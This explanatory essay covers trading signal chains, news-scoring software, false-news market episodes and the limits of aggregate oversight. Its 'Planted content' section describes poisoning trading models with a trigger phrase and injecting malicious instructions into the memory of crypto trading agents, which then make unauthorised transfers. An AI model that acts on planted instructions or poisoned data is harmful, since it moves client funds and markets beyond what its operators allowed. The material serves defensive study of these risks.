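# Trading systems that act on machine-generated signals, and what their human overseers can see

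## How a trade is built from the outputs of other machines

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to choose or carry out purchases and sales in financial markets. It developed as trading moved over many years from telephones and paper to electronic venues. Many firms now rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions, according to *AI in Trading*, a February 2026 review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for the wholesale markets. These firms are banks, investment funds and specialist trading houses, and they trade assets such as shares, bonds and currencies.

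Engineers usually split the work of trading among several programs, with later programs using the output of earlier ones as input. A signal chain is the sequence of programs that turns data into a signal, then a forecast, then a position and finally an order. Programs that come before a given program in the chain are upstream of it, and those that come after are downstream.

### The parts of the chain

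A signal is a number or label that a program produces to predict a price or another market quantity. It might be the gap between a share's price today and its average over the past month, or a score between −1 and +1 for the tone of a company announcement. A score of +0.4 is not enough on its own to determine whether to buy or how much.

That conversion begins in the forecast model, which turns signals into an expected price change over a stated period, such as the next hour. Practitioners also call it an alpha model, where "alpha" means return beyond that of the market as a whole. In the simplest version, the forecast is a weighted sum of the signals, with weights that a researcher has fitted to past data. Machine learning replaces this sum with a more flexible function, which might give a news score more weight on a quiet afternoon than on a busy morning.

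A portfolio optimiser turns forecasts into positions. The textbook version chooses the holdings with the highest expected profit after subtracting trading costs and a penalty for risk. With one asset and no costs, it chooses the position x that maximises a·x − ½·k·v·x², where a is the forecast return, v is the variance of that return and k is a number that represents the firm's aversion to risk. The solution is x = a / (k·v), so the position doubles if the forecast doubles and halves if the variance doubles. With hundreds of assets, the holding in each one also depends on the forecasts for all the others and on how their prices move together. A fund may therefore sell a share with a mildly positive forecast because the sale offsets the risk of a more attractive holding.

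An execution algorithm splits the decided trade into orders, because a large order sent at once tends to push the price against the sender, and chooses each order's time, size and venue. One common design aims to match the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the day's average price with each trade weighted by its size. If the algorithm's volume forecast puts 15% of the day's trading in the first half-hour, it sends about 15% of the order then.

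An order from the execution algorithm must pass a gateway control, an automatic check independent of the trading model, before it reaches the market. The simplest example is a maximum order size.

None of this requires artificial intelligence. For years, many chains used an ordinary regression to forecast and fixed rules to execute trades. FMSB places AI and older statistical methods on a spectrum rather than drawing a hard line between them. The spectrum runs from regressions and simple decision trees, through machine-learning methods such as gradient boosting, to deep learning, reinforcement learning and finally generative AI, which includes large language models. The amount of AI in a chain therefore doesn't determine whether a person handles or approves individual orders.

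### Who stands where

Researchers work at the start of the process, choosing the data, fitting the models and testing them on past prices. Once a model is live, they mostly follow statistics about its accuracy. Traders work at a later stage. On an electronic desk, they set the algorithms' parameters, watch positions and profit, and step in when something looks wrong. They usually approve the strategy and its settings, seldom the individual order. Risk managers, who normally report to someone other than the head of trading, set limits and estimate how much the firm could lose. Compliance officers look for conduct that breaks market rules. Senior managers get summaries from all of these people and are accountable to regulators for the business.

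Firms divide these jobs differently, and in a small firm one person may hold several. Most of the staff see totals, such as net position, profit and loss, and risk measures, rather than individual signals and orders. The researcher works most closely with the signals but normally has no particular reason to look at the day's trades.

FMSB wants named people to be responsible for AI systems. In one of its examples, each system has a code owner and a separate business owner who oversees its use and risk. FMSB also states that human traders are ultimately responsible for oversight and intervention.

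### A currency dealer's chain, step by step

The first case study in the FMSB review shows how these parts work together at a liquidity provider in spot foreign exchange, where currencies are traded for near-immediate delivery. This dealer continuously quotes a price at which it will buy a currency and a slightly higher price at which it will sell, and streams both directly to clients and trading venues. The dealer is an illustrative example, though FMSB drew its observations from discussions with practitioners across its membership. The case study describes the dealer's programs in detail but barely covers what staff see on their screens, so the remarks below on that subject are inferences from the controls and ordinary desk practice.

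The system first collects market data, the dealer's own positions and exposures, and unstructured material such as news feeds, central bank data and analyst reports. Large language models turn the unstructured material into numbers or labels. These include sentiment signals, which indicate whether the tone is good or bad for a currency, and macro signals, which concern the wider economy. A researcher could easily compare a handful of articles with their scores and judge whether they fit. For a continuous feed, the practical check is to test statistically whether the scores over some months were related to later price movements. FMSB finds this reassuring because firms have long known how to evaluate signals. The dealer also keeps the language model several steps away from clients and venues because it is slow for a market where quotes change many times a second.

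In the second step, analytical models take the signals from step one as input, so they work partly from machine output. Alpha models forecast prices or the interest that clients are likely to show. Risk models compare the dealer's positions with the amount of risk it is willing to carry, and market impact models estimate what a trade will cost. All of these outputs are again numbers. Staff can follow forecast errors and risk totals, but they would have more trouble saying how much of a given forecast came from the news score, especially as the dealer refines all these models on live market, position and execution data. A model may change slightly during the day, and the execution data used to update it include the results of the chain's own earlier trades. FMSB therefore asks for the same testing as for any other model that updates in real time, plus real-time controls to detect problems.

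This chain has no portfolio optimiser. A dealer has less choice over its holdings than a fund does, because much of what it owns is whatever clients have just sold to it. The risk models and the prices in the next step together determine the size of the position.

In step three, the forecasts, costs and risk readings enter the execution and pricing algorithms, which determine how, where and when to trade. The dealer uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more, to improve the execution of orders and to "skew" the quotes to clients. Skewing means moving both the buying and selling prices up or down to attract one kind of trade and discourage the other. A dealer with too many euros lowers both prices slightly, so that fewer clients sell it euros and more buy them. This step produces the first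 output in the chain that anyone outside the firm can trade against. A trader sees the resulting position, the completed trades and the profit. The quotes also appear on a screen, but they change too fast for anyone to assess each one.

Step four is the gateway, where automated controls check each proposed trade against limits on position, size and price, and allow or refuse it before execution. A person would normally learn of the refusals. Rules on algorithmic trading in the EU and elsewhere require such controls. FMSB stresses that they lie outside the AI layer, so that a fault in a model does not disable the check on it. The controls limit the damage a bad model can do, but they do not test the forecast behind an order, so an order of normal size at a normal price passes even if the forecast is poor.

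In this invented example, the dealer quotes the euro at $1.0999 to buy and $1.1001 to sell when a headline hints at a cut in European interest rates. The language model's score for the euro falls from 0 to −0.5. The alpha model, which has learned a weight for that score, predicts that the euro will fall by about 0.01%. The pricing algorithm lowers both quotes by $0.0001, to $1.0998 and $1.1000. The lower selling price attracts clients, and over the next few minutes the dealer sells more euros than it buys. Every trade is within the limits. The trader sees the net euro position drift below zero, although nobody on the desk had concluded that the euro would fall.

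FMSB judges that AI adds limited risk to such a system compared with non-AI models, and that existing frameworks manage the risks comprehensively. This is an informed opinion, but FMSB is an interested party. It describes itself as a private-sector, market-led organisation, and its members include firms that run these systems. Its case study describes in plausible detail how the parts fit together, but the scenario is constructed and includes no record of losses or near misses, so it does not show that the controls are sufficient.

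### Support tools, input modules and system logic

FMSB classifies uses of AI in wholesale markets by their role in the trading process. Support tools take over clerical or reading work, such as drafting research reports, reviewing trade documents, or creating trade tickets from requests in chat messages. They typically do not interact with the market.

Input modules supply a larger trading system with estimates, such as price and volume forecasts, liquidity measures and predictions of how often clients will accept a quote. FMSB gives the example of a VWAP algorithm in which AI models forecast price and volume, while conventional code splits, schedules and sends the orders.

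System logic is AI that determines what the trading system does. It includes smart order routers, which select the venue for each order, and would include a trading bot authorised to act on someone's behalf. The router's choices may be simple, but it makes them at great speed and scale. A bot that imitates a trader's judgement has a harder task, even if it trades rarely. FMSB's most extreme example is a longer-term possibility in which AI replaces all the rules and has broad discretion to invest, trade and monitor its own performance.

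FMSB found that input modules are the use people cite most. It gives no count, so this is an impression from conversations with members, but it is plausible. Trading firms have used statistics to estimate prices and volumes for decades, and they can replace an old estimator with a better one without changing the surrounding code. Their existing routines for checking models still apply, since even an unexplained forecast can be compared with the price that followed. The component that interacts with the market is still conventional software.

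FMSB accurately describes these modules as one step removed from execution, but they can still determine the size of a trade. In the optimiser formula above, x = a / (k·v), once the firm has fixed k and estimated v, the trade's size depends only on the forecast a. A module informs the decision if a trader reads its forecast and then decides, but it in effect makes the decision, within any limits, if a formula converts the forecast into a trade and a router sends it.

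In the case study, FMSB calls all of the dealer's models isolated input components that do not directly trigger market-facing actions. But it also says that the reinforcement-learning model in step three produces recommendations designed for action in the market, and that this heightens model risk. A program that shifts live quotes, with only automatic limits between it and the client, is hard to tell apart from system logic.

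### How far practice had gone by late 2026

The broadest recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The rise is uncertain because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between editions. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also cautions that the results describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

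The questions on AI agents went to a smaller group, the 105 firms that completed the full survey. An AI agent is a system built on a language model or a learning algorithm that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal. Of these firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. A firm could report more than one kind:

| Kind of agent in use | Share of the 105 firms |
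|---|---|
| Supports decisions that people make | 80% |
| Executes actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acts with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Initiates and executes actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. The first row uses the word "agent" loosely, since a system that only recommends an action leaves someone else to carry it out. Even with plans for the coming year included, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, and the figures for initiating payments and approving customer outcomes were no higher. The respondents include insurers and other firms that may trade only as a side activity, so the share among active trading houses could be different. Use was also concentrated, with the ten largest users accounting for 43% of all the AI systems that respondents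 reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

The question behind the 9% figure was about agents that execute trades, so the figure doesn't measure the share of firms in which AI affects trades. A dealer like the one in the FMSB case study could truthfully answer that it has no such agent, even though language-model scores and learned forecasts feed into every price it quotes.

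Reports from large institutions are consistent with the survey. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Financial Times report of 13 November. A week later, the trade publication Risk.net reported traders' own views in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026). The traders cited the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They know the work better than most, but they also have a stake in whether agents take it over.

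Findings from outside the UK are a little more mixed. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed local affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that 30% of respondents already used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, mostly for tasks such as retrieving data, drafting and writing software, but also for some trading-related activities. In the United States, every large bank uses agents somewhere in its business, according to Reuters' *米大手銀行、AIエージェントの暴走防止で管理強化 OpenAI事案を受け*, a Japanese-language story from November 2026. Its list of uses includes *torihiki*, which can mean market trading or transactions in general, so it does not establish that agents at those banks place orders in a market.

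FMSB stated categorically in February that current market-facing AI does not operate with full autonomy. That statement is based on what its members told it, just as the British and Hong Kong surveys are based on what regulated firms reported about themselves. None of the three covers people who run trading bots on their own accounts.

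## When the signal itself was written by a machine

In the FMSB case study, the currency dealer ran its own language model over news feeds to produce sentiment scores. Other firms buy such scores from a vendor. The text being scored may also come from software. News agencies publish computer-generated articles, data terminals carry summaries written by language models, and AI agents post on public websites.

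A vendor's score arrives over a paid feed with a timestamp and a company identifier, so a downstream program can confirm who sent it and when. The firm can also test past scores against later prices. But the program can't determine from the score alone whether the underlying article was true, or whether the vendor's software matched it to the right company.

A trading program can confirm who published a news agency article and when, and sometimes a label shows that software wrote it. The program can't confirm the figures in the article without getting them separately from the company. It can look up the name, age and number of followers of an account that posts on a social platform, but these do not establish whether a person or an AI agent wrote the post, or whether fifty accounts repeating it have the same owner.

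### How an article becomes a score

Vendors sell news scores as "news analytics". RavenPack, a large vendor, uses software to score every article on the Dow Jones Newswire and sends customers the results about 0.3 seconds after the article appears. *First to "Read" the News* (Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) describes how these scores work and measures their effect on US share prices.

The software starts by matching names in the text to a list of companies, a task called entity recognition. Abbreviations, subsidiaries and product names make this difficult. In January 2010 the newswire reported a share buyback by "Internet Cap Grp", and RavenPack's software at the time failed to connect the story with Internet Capital Group, perhaps because of the abbreviation.

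Each company in the article then gets a relevance score from 0 to 100. A company scores 100 if it plays an important part in an event whose type the software can identify, such as a takeover. If the software can't identify the type of event, a company named in the headline scores between 90 and 100. A bank that advises on a takeover scores about 20. RavenPack recommends that customers ignore scores below 90, and von Beschwitz and colleagues found that a company's share price on average hardly moved after articles in which it scored below 90.

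Novelty scoring is meant to separate a first report from its repetitions. The usual method compares an article with others published about the same company within a fixed window, such as the past day, and lowers the score if it finds a close match. A program that searches only the past day will therefore treat a six-year-old story as new if someone publishes it again.

One old method of scoring sentiment counts words from fixed lists. If P is the number of positive words and N the number of negative ones, a simple score is (P − N) / (P + N), so an article with two positive and six negative words scores −0.5. Another method scores the type of event, counting a buyback as good news and a downgrade as bad. A language model can instead label the passage as a whole, which helps with sentences such as "losses were smaller than feared", where a word count would probably go wrong.

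RavenPack scores articles from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. It produces an event score when the software can identify the type of event, and a composite of several sentiment measures for every article. Among the relevant articles in the 2009–2012 sample, the software identified the event in only 35%. The composite score was exactly neutral for 47%, so it gave customers no clear direction on those articles.

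Suppose a company called Acme agrees to sell a division to Birch, with Northern Bank as adviser. An article about the deal produces three rows of data, one for each company. Acme and Birch might each have a relevance of 100 but different sentiment scores, while Northern Bank has a relevance of about 20. A trading program with a relevance cutoff of 90 keeps the first two rows and drops the bank's. If the software that produced the rows confused Birch with a company of a similar name, the trading program couldn't detect the error from the row.

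### Separating the score from the news

The effect of a news score is hard to measure because the news comes out at almost the same moment. If a share rises after a favourable article with a favourable score, traders may have reacted to either. Von Beschwitz and colleagues addressed this by using RavenPack's own mistakes. The company launched its fast service in April 2009, revised it in mid-2011 and released a third version in September 2012. It also ran each version on old articles going back to February 2004. The researchers could therefore compare the score customers originally received for an article with the score the improved software later gave it.

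The researchers treated ratings from the new software, the third version, as the best measure of which articles were relevant. The flagged articles are the 314,570 pairs of articles and companies, from after the launch, that the old and new software both rated as highly relevant. The missed articles are another 7,342 pairs that the new software rated as highly relevant but the old software had either rated below 90 or not linked. The false alarms are pairs that the old software had rated as highly relevant but the new software did not.

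If the score itself moves prices, the market should react faster to flagged articles than to missed ones of equal importance. The researchers measured reaction speed by dividing the size of the price move in the first five seconds by the sum of that move and the move over the rest of two minutes. The first window opens one second before the article. For a share that rises 2 cents in the first window and 6 cents in the second, the result is 25%. They chose five seconds because a computer can trade in that time but a person can hardly read an article and act on it.

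The score averaged 13.2% and was 1.3 percentage points higher for flagged articles than for missed ones, a difference of about 10% of the average. The share of two-minute trading volume that fell in the first five seconds averaged 5.8% and was 0.5 percentage points higher for flagged articles. Flagged articles with a positive or negative sentiment score also moved the price 0.45 basis points further in that direction within five seconds than missed ones did. A basis point is a hundredth of 1%, so on a $50 share this is about a fifth of a cent.

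When Genzyme, a biotechnology company, announced a $2 billion buyback in May 2010, for example, the old software flagged the release correctly, and much of the price reaction came within five seconds. When the bank Associated Banc-Corp reported higher earnings in April 2009, the old software recognised the company but not the type of news, and gave the article a relevance score of 61. The price did not change for eight seconds, and most of the move came after about a minute.

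Trading also became more expensive. The effective spread, a measure of what traders pay to buy or sell immediately, widened more after flagged articles than after others. The researchers divided the spread after each article by the sum of the spreads before and after, so 0.5 means no change. Flagged articles raised this ratio by 0.013, a widening of about 5% if the spread would otherwise have stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to dealers without the scores, who pull back for a few seconds because they suspect that the other side has better information.

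The articles the old software missed may have been unusual in other ways, so the researchers repeated the comparison for 2004 to early 2009, when the fast service didn't exist and nobody could have traded on its scores. The differences in speed, volume and direction all disappeared. In that earlier period, missed and flagged articles were also followed by price moves of about the same size over two minutes. This is good evidence that the articles themselves were comparable.

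It does not rule out the influence of other news-reading programs, which spread during the same years. If they misread the same abbreviations and odd headlines, they would account for part of the measured effect. But the gap opens in the year RavenPack launched, which favours the researchers' interpretation. They also point out that their method captures only one vendor's effect, so the total effect of automated news reading is probably larger. The direction of the finding is well supported, but the measured sizes apply to one vendor's software, which is now well over a decade old.

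Traders seem to have kept track of the vendor's accuracy. The researchers calculated how well the sentiment scores had predicted two-minute price moves in each industry over the previous six months. Where this figure was one standard deviation higher, the effect of a score on the five-second price move was 57% to 100% larger, depending on how finely the researchers divided the industries. The trading programs may have adjusted their own weights, or staff may have changed the settings by hand. Either way, users were judging the scores by their results and didn't need to know how the vendor produced them.

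### What happened after a false alarm

On 23 May 2012 the software company SPS Commerce announced that NetSuite, a larger software company, had named it partner of the year. The news was about SPS Commerce, but the scoring software in use that day gave it a relevance of 96 for NetSuite, with positive sentiment. The improved version later gave it 20. NetSuite's share price jumped at once and gave back part of the gain after about 30 seconds.

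Von Beschwitz and colleagues found a similar pattern across false alarms as a group. Prices initially reacted about as much as they did to relevant articles. The move began to reverse after 30 seconds, roughly the time a fast human reader would need, and most of it had reversed within two minutes. The five-second move in the direction of the score was about half a basis point larger than for false alarms from before the launch.

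The evidence for the initial error is stronger than the evidence for the correction. The estimated reversal, about 0.66 basis points, is close in size to the initial move but not statistically significant, so the case for it depends largely on a graph of average prices. The false alarms also had some relevance, since even before the launch they came with larger price moves than articles that both versions rated as unimportant. The researchers therefore compared them with earlier false alarms instead of with unimportant articles.

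Von Beschwitz and colleagues compare the pattern to a miniature flash crash, a sudden price move that quickly reverses. The move is similar in shape but tiny, at half a basis point, or about a quarter of a cent on a $50 share. The journal version by von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020), under the same main title, more mildly describes small price distortions that the market corrects quickly. *Inaccurate News Analytics*, a commentary from CAIA, a professional association for investment managers, adds that 30 seconds is long enough for a firm with better software to profit from the mistake. That profit would come from the firms that had trusted the faulty score, and the chance to earn it gives others a reason to correct the price.

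The correction depends on the source text being accurate. In the NetSuite case, an accurate press release received the wrong score, so anyone who opened the release could see the error. If the text is false and the software interprets it correctly, a human reader will reach the same conclusion as the machine. These findings therefore give little reason to expect the same correction when the news itself is false.

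### Articles written by software and filings written for it

In 2014, the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, began publishing earnings reports written by software. The programs combined figures from a company's press release with analysts' forecasts and the recent share price, and AP distributed the articles within hours. *Capital Market Effects of Media Synthesis and Dissemination* (Blankespoor, deHaan and Zhu, 2018) studied how these articles affected trading. AP introduced them for different companies at different times, so the researchers could compare companies that already had automated coverage with those that did not yet have it. Many of the companies had received little or no press attention before.

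Trading volume and liquidity rose for companies that gained automated articles. The researchers found no evidence that prices absorbed the earnings news faster or more slowly, which is consistent with the articles containing only public figures that a fast trading program could have taken from the company's own release hours before. The articles probably increased trading by bringing small companies to the attention of people who would not otherwise have looked them up.

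AP articles have the opposite effect on liquidity from RavenPack's scores, but the two findings are compatible. RavenPack's scores give paying customers a head start of a few seconds, during which others are wary of trading with them. By the time an AP article reaches everyone, that head start is over.

Summaries raise a different problem because they leave things out. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, notes that Bloomberg now offers AI-written summaries of earnings calls on its terminals. If a trading firm scores a summary that omits a remark about a lost customer, the score can't reflect that remark. The firm could detect the omission by scoring the full transcript as well, but then it would have little need to score the summary. Omissions are harder to detect when the firm buys a finished score that the vendor's software produced from a summary.

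Companies have noticed that programs read what they publish. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang (2023) used download patterns at the US securities regulator's public archive to estimate how many of each company's readers were machines. Companies with more machine readers published filings that were easier for software to process, for instance with tables that a program can separate cleanly from the text. They also avoided words that the software was likely to count as negative.

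The timing suggests that companies did this on purpose. In 2011 two finance researchers, Loughran and McDonald, published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, and it became a standard tool for scoring filings. Companies whose filings had many machine readers then used fewer words from this list, relative to words that only a general-purpose dictionary classed as negative. Better business results would not easily explain why words from one list declined and words from the other did not. The study also found a further shift after 2018, when BERT, an early language model from Google, gave investors another way to measure tone.

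A firm that scores filings by counting listed words may have fitted the weights on filings from years when nobody wrote with the list in mind. If managers later replace listed words with milder ones, the score rises although the business has not changed. The firm can see from its forecast errors that the score has become less useful, but not why. The same may happen with speech. AFM cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that companies use generative AI to anticipate analysts' questions and refine their prepared remarks, while investors use similar tools on the transcripts.

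Favourable wording does not always mislead software. RavenPack's effect on prices was strongest for companies' own press releases. In an intermediate version of their study, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2018) attributed this to press releases being more timely and easier for algorithms to interpret. The journal version explained it by saying that the scores were particularly good at "seeing through" the favourable spin in releases. The effect's concentration in press releases is therefore better established than the reason for it. Scores can also discount one form of spin and still be affected by another, since scores based on classifying events will be less sensitive to word choice than those based on counting words.

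### When the text itself is false

United Airlines' parent company, UAL, filed for bankruptcy in December 2002 and emerged in 2006. In September 2008, a newspaper article about the 2002 filing appeared among the most-viewed business stories on the website of the *South Florida Sun-Sentinel*. The page did not show the article's original date. A Google News crawler, a program that searches websites for new articles, found the link and indexed the story as current. On Monday 8 September, an employee of a small research firm found it in a search and posted a summary to Bloomberg terminals, where traders saw it.

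UAL's shares fell by as much as 76% within minutes, until Nasdaq halted trading. They recovered most of the loss once the company had denied the story, but ended the day 11.2% below the previous close. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011) estimates that the false story continued to depress the price for several trading days. The correction was much slower than the two minutes for RavenPack's false alarms, despite the company's denial.

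An automatic list revived the article and a crawler gave it the wrong date, but a person then passed it to the market without noticing that it described events from 2002. It is less clear whether programs or people did the selling. Programs that scan headlines for words such as "bankruptcy" may well have sold first, but the fall took minutes, long enough for people to read the headline and sell too. A sound novelty check that compared the story with more than six years of earlier news would have caught the error, and so would a careful human reader.

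The episode of 7 April 2025 began with a television interview. Share prices were falling after new US tariffs, and the interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether the president would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett answered that the president would decide. Later that morning, posts on the social network X claimed the president was considering one. According to AFM, one of the posts came from an account with just over 1,100 followers. Within minutes, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%. It lost that gain when the White House denied the claim.

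Newsrooms did much to spread the rumour. The business channel CNBC showed it in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published a headline that drew on CNBC. Both later corrected themselves. CNBC said it had aired the unconfirmed information while following the market's moves in real time, so the rise in prices apparently helped the rumour reach a wider audience.

AFM presents the episode as a feedback loop in which trading models ingested the false post and set off synchronised reactions. That is plausible, because many firms monitor social media automatically and the first moves were fast. But AFM's evidence is the post and the index figures, which don't show who bought. Records of individual orders, with the type of trader behind each one, could settle the question. Without them, journalists are the documented link between the post and the wider market, and the share of the buying that came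 from programs is unknown.

The same argument followed a false Twitter report of an explosion at the White House in April 2013. Some observers blamed algorithms for the brief fall in share prices, as von Beschwitz and colleagues recount, while others mainly blamed human traders. In 2000, before vendors sold sub-second news scores, a fake press release about Emulex, a maker of computer networking equipment, wiped $2.2 billion off the company's value in 16 minutes, according to Wang and Saxena (2026) in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. A sharp market reaction to false news is therefore weak evidence that modern news-reading software caused it.

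The tariff rumour would also have passed a check for plausibility. Two days later, the president did announce a 90-day pause for most countries. The rumour had no source on 7 April, but a program that counted reports would have missed that too, because X, CNBC and Reuters all seemed to agree. CNBC had no confirmation of its own, and Reuters had drawn on CNBC.

### Planted content

Someone who wants to move a price can try to exploit these weaknesses. Manipulators have traditionally placed misleading orders or deceived people. AFM describes an indirect method, in which an attacker alters the data that trading models take in so that the models' trades move the price. It suggests that regulators may need to reinterpret EU market abuse rules to cover this.

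An attacker can use false or mislabelled training examples to teach a model a wrong relationship, such as a favourable reaction to a certain phrase. The fault may have no effect until that phrase appears. An attacker can also target the live inputs of a model already in use, for instance by posting false text on a site from which the operator automatically collects data. The model then works as designed but produces a wrong signal, so a check on the code, or on whether the model has changed, would find nothing wrong.

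AI agents that keep a long-term memory can also be manipulated through what they store. AFM cites academic work on cryptocurrency trading agents in which researchers inserted malicious instructions into stored messages and past records. The agents could then make unauthorised transfers that appeared consistent with their original goals. A false entry in memory can influence decisions long after a false headline would have gone out of date. Staff looking for the cause of such a decision would probably start with that day's news.

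It is unclear how exposed working trading systems are. AFM relies on an analysis of 680 million citations by the company Profound, which found that major AI products often draw on user-written sites. Google's AI Overviews cited the discussion forum Reddit more than authoritative sources, and Reddit accounted for over 6% of citations by Perplexity, an AI search service. These figures are for consumer products. They show that planted forum posts could reach an AI-written answer, and then the models of a trading firm that uses such answers as input, but they don't show how many firms do this. AFM also cites a 2024 survey by Mercer, an investment consultancy, in which 43% of investment managers used AI to bring unconventional or unstructured data into their models, but such data includes satellite images and weather records as well as social media.

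The volume of posts about a company is harder to interpret when AI agents write some of them. The AFM gives the example of Moltbook, a social platform where large numbers of agents post and amplify one another's content with little human involvement. A program that measures sentiment by counting posts treats more posts as a sign that more people hold an opinion, but on a platform of agents, one operator can produce all of the sentiment it measures. Agents that repeat and rephrase each other's posts would have much the same effect on the count, even if no one intended to deceive.

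Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for language-model trading systems, seven of which came with published code, to see whether their designers guard against false sources. They looked for two safeguards, provenance (a record of where an item came from and how it reached the system) and corroboration (a check that independent sources report the same thing). None of the 15 papers described both.

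They also gave three language models a position in a share and showed them false news. All three models sold the entire position after a single fake headline, and did the same after the press release from the Emulex hoax. The weakness is that they sold everything because of one unverified item. Selling is sensible if the news is true, so the result doesn't mean that the models misunderstood it. Many human traders made the same mistake with Emulex in 2000, although they could have telephoned the company to check.

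The review covers academic designs, and commercial systems may have protections that no paper describes. FMSB's dealer, for example, combines its news scores with market data and its own positions, so a single headline would have less influence. The ratings also involve judgement. When Wang and Saxena had a language model rate the same designs, it disagreed with the human experts on 53% of the individual judgements. They took this as a reason to keep human experts for fine-grained scoring, but it also suggests that the criteria leave room for interpretation. The finding that all 15 papers lack both safeguards depends less on such fine distinctions. The missing safeguards matter outside universities too, because Wang and Saxena report that builders of working agents copy a few of the published designs.

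A firm can partly protect itself against planted content by restricting its models to sources with a known publisher, keeping the original text behind every score, and giving less weight to a claim that traces back to one account. Past accuracy is a weaker safeguard than it looks. RavenPack's users gave more weight to scores that had recently been accurate, which is reasonable when errors are accidental, but an attacker could exploit this by posting true information for months before the false item.

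A program that waits for a second, independent report to corroborate the first also gives up the few seconds' lead that customers of a fast news feed pay for. A pension fund that adjusts its holdings once a week loses almost nothing by waiting. But a firm that trades on headlines may decide that it earns more from being early on true stories than it loses on the occasional false one, in which case it will knowingly trade on some news that nobody has checked.

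## What an aggregate report shows and what it hides

A false news score can affect the positions of every program that uses it, but the trader in charge of those programs sees only one net position and one profit figure. AFM concludes that human oversight is essential to prevent trading models from processing distorted signals or passing them on. People who see only totals can't easily prevent this, even when every program is simple.

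The aggregate view shows a firm's staff totals, such as net position, profit and risk measures, instead of individual signals and orders. The firm's net position in a share is the sum of all its programs' holdings, with short positions counted as negative. A short position is a bet on a falling price, made by selling borrowed shares. If program i holds qᵢ shares, the net position is N = Σqᵢ. The gross position, G = Σ|qᵢ|, adds up the same holdings without their signs.

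A firm's net position is the sum of its programs' holdings, so an overseer who sees only the total can't work out what each program holds. A net position of zero might mean that no program holds anything, or that one holds a million shares and another is short a million. A total profit of $20,000 could likewise come from ten programs that each made $2,000, or from one that made $500,000 and nine that together lost $480,000. Value at risk, which estimates a loss that the firm should exceed on only a few days in a hundred, has the same limitation because it is usually calculated from net positions.

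### Secrecy, complexity and aggregation

A trading system is opaque to a person who can't tell why it traded as it did, so the same system can be opaque to a trader and clear to the researcher who built it. In her 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. An organisation may keep a system secret. The person examining it may be unable to read code. And a machine-learning model may combine so many variables that even a skilled programmer can't make sense of the calculation. On a trading desk, the last two both amount to complexity, but training helps only with the inability to read code.

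Burrell wrote about systems such as spam filters, which produce one decision at a time. Staff on a trading desk see the sum of many decisions, which adds another source of opacity. Suppose a trader oversees two programs and understands the documentation for both. One holds 1,000 shares for every 0.1 that a news score is above zero. The other shorts 1,000 shares for every 1% that the price has risen in the past week. Her screen shows a net position of zero. That could mean there is no news and the price hasn't moved, or it could mean the score is +0.5 and the price is up 5%, so that one program holds 5,000 shares and the other is short 5,000. She can't tell which from the screen, even though both rules are simple and nothing is secret.

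This trader needs the two holdings listed separately. Access to the code would end secrecy, and training or a simpler model would reduce complexity, but none of these would meet that need.

A system can be opaque for several reasons at once, and people can present one reason as another. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that commentators often overstate technical opacity, since an organisation can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable model. They are more concerned with deliberate opacity, where the people who run a system cite trade secrets to avoid scrutiny of their choices. Their argument concerns systems that make decisions about people, such as loan applicants, so it applies to trading only by analogy.

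Their proposal uses summary figures as a first check. Regulators would look at a system's error rates, which its operator can usually publish without revealing how the system works, and demand more information if the pattern looks suspicious. They ask for separate error rates for each social group, because an overall rate could hide a large difference between two groups. In a trading report, too, the choice of grouping determines which problems a reader can notice.

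### Four programs and one share

In this invented example, a fund runs four programs that trade the same share, priced at $50. Two use the same news score, and the other two use past prices.

| Program | Input | Holding (shares) |
|---|---|---|
| A | News score | +500,000 |
| B | Past prices | −480,000 |
| C | News score | +300,000 |
| D | Past prices | −310,000 |
| **Net** | | **+10,000** |
| **Gross** | | **1,590,000** |

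The trader's screen shows a net position of 10,000 shares, worth $500,000. If the price typically moves 2% a day, the fund makes or loses about $10,000 a day on the position, which is too little to prompt a meeting.

The vendor then finds a fault in the news score and withdraws it. The fund has set A and C to close their positions when they have no score, so together they sell 800,000 shares. B and D carry on as before. The fund's position goes from +10,000 to −790,000 shares, a short position worth $39.5 million, and the typical daily gain or loss rises to about $790,000. If 4 million shares change hands on a normal day, the sale is a fifth of the day's volume and will probably push the price down. Overseers could not have predicted the sale or its effects from the net figure.

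The fund could instead have told A and C to keep their holdings and use the last score they received. That would have avoided a sudden sale, but $40 million of shares would then have depended on a score the vendor had withdrawn.

Large offsetting positions like these can build up without much trading in the market, because firms match their own programs' orders against each other. *A Spectral Model of Turnover Reduction* (2014) gives the example of a hedge fund in which one strategy wants to buy $1 million of Microsoft shares while another wants to sell the same amount. The fund can match the two orders internally and save the cost of making both trades in the market.

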